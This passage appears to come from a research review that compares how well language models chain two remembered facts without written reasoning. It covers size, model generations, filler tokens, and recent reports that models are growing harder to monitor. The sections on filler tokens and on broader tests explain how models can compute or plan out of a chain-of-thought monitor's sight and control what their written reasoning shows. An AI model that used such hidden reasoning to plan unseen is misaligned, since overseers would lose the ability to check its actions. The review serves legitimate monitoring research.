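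SOCRATES gives more direct evidence, because Yang and colleagues used it to measure correct answers and compared models on common-known sets. They tested 41 models and examined the effect of size in four families. GPT-4o composed 6.7 percentage points more of the shared questions than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2.4 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Larger models also did better in the Mistral family (12, 22 and 123 billion parameters) and the Qwen 2.5 family (32 and 72 billion). Yang and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

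The differences are 118 questions for GPT-4o and 31 for Gemini, which implies common-known sets of roughly 1,760 and 1,290 questions. With samples this large, even the Gemini difference is probably not noise. Chance could plausibly explain it only if Pro and Flash had disagreed on about 250 questions or more, which is unlikely when models get so few right.

Whether 6.7 points is a marginal improvement depends on GPT-4o mini's score. GPT-4o's conditional accuracy was 7.6% on the questions whose single facts it knew. If it also scored 7.6% on the questions whose facts both models knew, GPT-4o mini scored 0.9%, and GPT-4o composed facts about eight times as often. If GPT-4o scored 15% on those shared questions, GPT-4o mini scored 8.3%, and GPT-4o composed facts less than twice as often. Either change looks small as a compositionality gap, which falls only from 99% to 92% or from 92% to 85%.

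The overall difference also doesn't show which kind of question improved. GPT-4o composed 84.5% of the country questions it knew and 5.7% of the year questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet composed 82.6% and 6.7%. SOCRATES has 166 country questions, so in principle most of GPT-4o's 118 extra successes could come from them, in which case size would have done almost nothing for year questions. If the extra successes came mainly from year questions, size would have helped with the type that is hardest for models.

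The trend would reverse if the gap were defined as the difference between CoT composability and latent accuracy. Both descriptions are accurate, because on the common-known sets larger models composed slightly more facts silently and many more when they could write out the steps, so the difference grew with size.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a much larger effect of size on the own-known sets from their four pooled tasks (400 cases in all):

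| Family | Smallest and largest model | Compositionality gap | Conditional accuracy | Average gain per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B and 405B | 72% → 39% | 28% → 61% | 3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 | 1B and 32B | 74% → 49% | 26% → 51% | 5 points |

Conditional accuracy roughly doubled in both families. Each step up in size brought a smaller improvement than the one before, which the averages per doubling don't show. The gap didn't shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version.

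This last comparison does not show that size stops helping at 70 billion parameters. The larger model had also gone through instruction tuning, which could have made it worse at continuing a bare list of examples, the format that Khandelwal and Pavlick used. The samples are also small. If each model knew both facts in 250 of the 400 cases, a gap of 39% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed.

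The overall decline is too large to be noise, but it could become an increase if failures were counted as a share of all cases, not just those where the model knows both facts. Suppose the smallest Llama 3 could solve both hops in 30% of all cases and the largest in 80% (these numbers are again invented). Failures despite knowing both facts would then rise from 22% of all cases to 31%. This measure would rise for Llama 3 if the share of cases where the model knows both facts grew by a factor of more than 72/39, or about 1.8. For OLMo 2, a factor of 1.5 would be enough. Growth of this size is quite possible, because a small model often lacks at least one of the facts.

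Several differences between the studies could explain why Khandelwal and Pavlick found a drop of 33 points where Yang and colleagues found single-digit gains. The largest Llama 3 is 405 times the size of the smallest, while the larger Qwen model in the SOCRATES comparison is only 2.25 times the size of the smaller one. At 3.8 points per doubling, the Qwen pair would differ by only about 4 points. The tasks also differ. Khandelwal and Pavlick's four include arithmetic and translation, and one has a country as the bridge entity, the type that models in SOCRATES compose best. They didn't filter out shortcuts, so part of the gain could come from memorized links between, say, a national park and its country's capital. Their models also had to infer each task from ten examples. A larger model may be better at this, which would raise its score without any change in how well it chains facts.

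Selection and pooling could also account for some of the drop, for the reasons given in the previous section. Repeating the comparison separately for each task, using only the cases that all the Llama models know, would remove both problems.

Karmim and colleagues found no improvement among models at the lower end of the size range, but their test used invented people, and the training text presented facts about them only one at a time.

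### Nineteen models on real facts

Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions about real facts from Biran and colleagues' dataset, such as who founded the record label of the Centurians. After the knowledge check and exclusions described earlier, they compared each model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought. They concluded that the gap between the two "may be reducing with model scale."

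A shrinking difference of this kind is fairly strong evidence that latent accuracy rose. If CoT composability doesn't fall as models grow, the difference can shrink only if latent accuracy rises. Conditional two-hop accuracy would then improve too. But latent accuracy can also rise while the difference grows, as the SOCRATES results show. Even when latent accuracy rises, failures as a share of all questions could go up if the larger models knew enough additional facts.

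The difference between CoT and latent accuracy appears to shrink with scale on the dataset from Biran and colleagues and grows on SOCRATES. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this. The bridge entity is often an organization or a place in the Biran dataset, while in SOCRATES it is nearly always a year. Nobody checked the Biran dataset against training documents to remove questions whose head and answer entities appear together, so models may have memorized many of the answers. Larger models would probably have memorized more of them, which would make the gap appear to shrink even if the models were no better at composing facts. Balesni and colleagues say they used invented facts because of this possibility.

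The test also mixes size with other changes. It included three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and two of Qwen 2.5, so size can be compared within those families. It also included models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, whose developers haven't published their sizes. The newest of these have more than a year of other improvements over the oldest. Balesni and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't always stop them from reasoning before the answer. The hedge in "may be reducing" therefore seems right.

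### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

The largest reported improvement comes from a comparison of model generations. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, whose dataset uses only facts that strong models almost always get right. In many of its questions, the bridge entity is a number or year, such as an atomic number or the year of a prize. People rarely write about facts combined this way, so a direct link between the head and answer entities is unlikely.

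Guessing would succeed less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it wrote out its reasoning. Missing facts and faulty questions can therefore explain very few of its failures when it answers without written reasoning.

On two-hop questions without written reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) was right 9.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 60%. Greenblatt added filler tokens to the prompt for Opus 4 and Gemini. Without them, the two models scored 17% and 46%, still above GPT-4.

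All the models answered the same questions. If they all knew nearly all the facts, the choice of denominator would hardly matter, and the compositionality gap would be about 90% for GPT-4, 69% for Opus 4 and 40% for Gemini. Correcting for chance increases the relative improvement. If guesses were right exactly 5% of the time, the corrected accuracies would be 4.9%, 27.4% and 57.9%. Gemini's score would be almost 12 times GPT-4's, compared with about six times before the correction.

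Models now seem able to silently chain facts through a number or a year. In SOCRATES, the best models in 2024 composed about 6% of questions with a year as the bridge entity, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in someone's birth year. Greenblatt's dataset also includes many questions about prize winners, and Gemini answered most of the dataset correctly. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions, prompts and exclusion rules all differ.

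Other recent models fall in a similar range. In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* reported conditional accuracies of 37–64% for three large open models on two-hop chains from memory.

As noted earlier, Gemini may sometimes have done hidden reasoning, in which case its 60% score is too high. Greenblatt thought a large effect was unlikely, and the trend holds without Gemini, since Opus 4's score is more than three times GPT-4's.

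A newer model isn't always better. Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 came out half a year later and knew virtually all the facts. Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since developers also try to make new models cheaper to run. This is only a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model, but the result makes it harder to use release date as a stand-in for size.

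### Did the older model lack the facts?

Greenblatt chose facts that strong recent models know, and GPT-4 may not have known as many of them. If so, some of the increase from 9.7% to 60% could reflect better knowledge rather than better composition.

Suppose GPT-4 composed facts exactly as well as Gemini 3 Pro but knew fewer of them. Its conditional accuracy would have to be 60%, so it would have to know both facts for a share k of the questions such that

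k × 60% = 9.7%,

which gives k ≈ 16%. If its knowledge of one fact were independent of its knowledge of the other, it would know only about 40% of the single facts. The table shows what follows from other assumptions about its knowledge:

| Assumed accuracy on single facts | Questions with both facts known | Conditional two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 11% |
| 80% | 64% | 15% |
| 60% | 36% | 27% |
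| 40% | 16% | 61% |

GPT-4 probably knew more than 40% of these facts, since it was the strongest public model of its time and many of the questions are about things like atomic numbers. If it knew 80%, correcting for the facts it didn't know would raise its score from about 10% to about 15%, which would leave most of the difference from Gemini unexplained.

The calculation also favors the objection, because it assumes that GPT-4 never guessed correctly. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly despite missing a fact, the equation becomes

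k × 60% + (1 − k) × 5% = 9.7%,

and k falls to 8.5%. GPT-4 would then have to know both facts for only about one question in twelve. Using Gemini's score of 46% without filler tokens makes the objection a little easier to defend. Ignoring lucky guesses, k would be 21%, and GPT-4 would have to know 46% of the single facts. This is still a very poor score for such a model.

A weaker version of the objection is more plausible. GPT-4 may have been able to state most of the facts but had trouble recalling some of them partway through a question. Differences in recall do seem to matter among the newer models, since Gemini's lead over Opus 4 nearly disappeared when Greenblatt kept only questions about elements and states. If so, better recall is hard to separate from better composition. But a model with this recall problem would still pass an ordinary knowledge check, so its failures would rightly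 count towards the compositionality gap.

### What filler tokens add

Greenblatt's filler tokens, the count to 300 mentioned earlier, raised the accuracy of both Opus 4 and Gemini, even though the tokens contain no information about the question and neither model selects them.

A model processes every token in its prompt, including the filler, and at each position it can use what it computed at earlier ones. The extra 300 positions therefore let it do more computation before it answers. For example, it could retrieve the first fact at some positions and try several times to use it to retrieve the second. Brauer and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek V3, where the intermediate numbers in a sum were much easier to see when the prompt contained a row of dots.

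But filler tokens don't give the model more layers. At each position, a layer can use only what lower layers have produced at that position and earlier ones, so a lower layer at a later filler position can't use a result that first appears in the top layer. A written chain of thought removes this limit. If a model identifies Lennon too late in its layers to look up his spouse, filler can help only by giving it another chance to identify him in an earlier layer.

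Filler raised both models' accuracy by 14 percentage points, and which model benefited more depends on how the gain is measured. Opus 4's accuracy rose by a factor of 1.8 and Gemini's by a factor of 1.3, which suggests that Opus 4 benefited more. But filler removed 17% of Opus 4's failures (14 of 83 points) and 26% of Gemini's (14 of 54), which suggests that Gemini did.

Filler tokens also complicate comparisons between studies. Yang and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues asked for an immediate answer without filler, so 17% and 46% are more comparable to their scores. With filler, the answer is still latent because the model writes no intermediate step, but the model can keep computing after the question ends. The higher scores are the relevant ones for someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, because the model answers 14% more of the questions with filler, and a monitor would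 see only a list of numbers that doesn't show how.

Older studies that found a large gap without filler tokens may therefore have measured how little room the prompt gave the model to compute, as well as how badly the model composes facts. The two effects of filler reported here come from strong models released in 2025, so weaker models may not gain as much.

### Broader tests of reasoning without written steps

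Two reports from late 2026 suggest that the newest models can do much more without writing out their reasoning, but neither measures how well they combine facts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. Its researchers warn that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of their tests required models to solve maths problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong maths competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved would take such a student about 6 minutes.

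This is a large jump between generations, but it can't be converted into a compositionality gap. A maths problem states most of what the model needs in the prompt, while a two-hop question requires it to recall two facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* found that models could combine two facts perfectly when the prompt supplied them and still fail many questions of the same kind from memory. The maths test also doesn't check separately whether the model can do each step. GPT-6 Astra may chain more steps silently than its predecessors, or it may have learned methods that need fewer steps.

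The time a person needs for a task also doesn't measure how many steps it involves. A person who knows both facts can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in a few seconds, yet models that solve maths problems that take people much longer may get such questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra would have to be tested on two-hop questions to show whether its compositionality gap is smaller than Gemini 3 Pro's. However, the maths result may be more informative for judging how much a model could plan without a monitor noticing because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model planning something harmful would often have the relevant facts in its context.

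In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how the stages of a model's development affect its ability to reason without a chain of thought. They found that this ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any training to follow instructions).

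Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p),

where N is the number of tokens in a text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Within a family, larger models usually have lower perplexity. Newer models can also reach lower perplexity through better data or longer training, without having more parameters. This makes perplexity a useful scale for comparing both kinds of progress, and it could help explain why neither size nor release date predicts latent reasoning very well.

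Wang, Pachocki and colleagues link reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to a separate improvement, a greater ability to control what appears in the chain of thought. If the same division holds for two-hop questions, later training could make a new model better at many tasks without improving its ability to compose facts silently. This would fit the comparison between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but there is no direct evidence that it explains the result.

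A model that predicts text better has usually learned more facts, so comparing models by perplexity would still require checking which single facts each model knows and using only questions whose facts all the models know.
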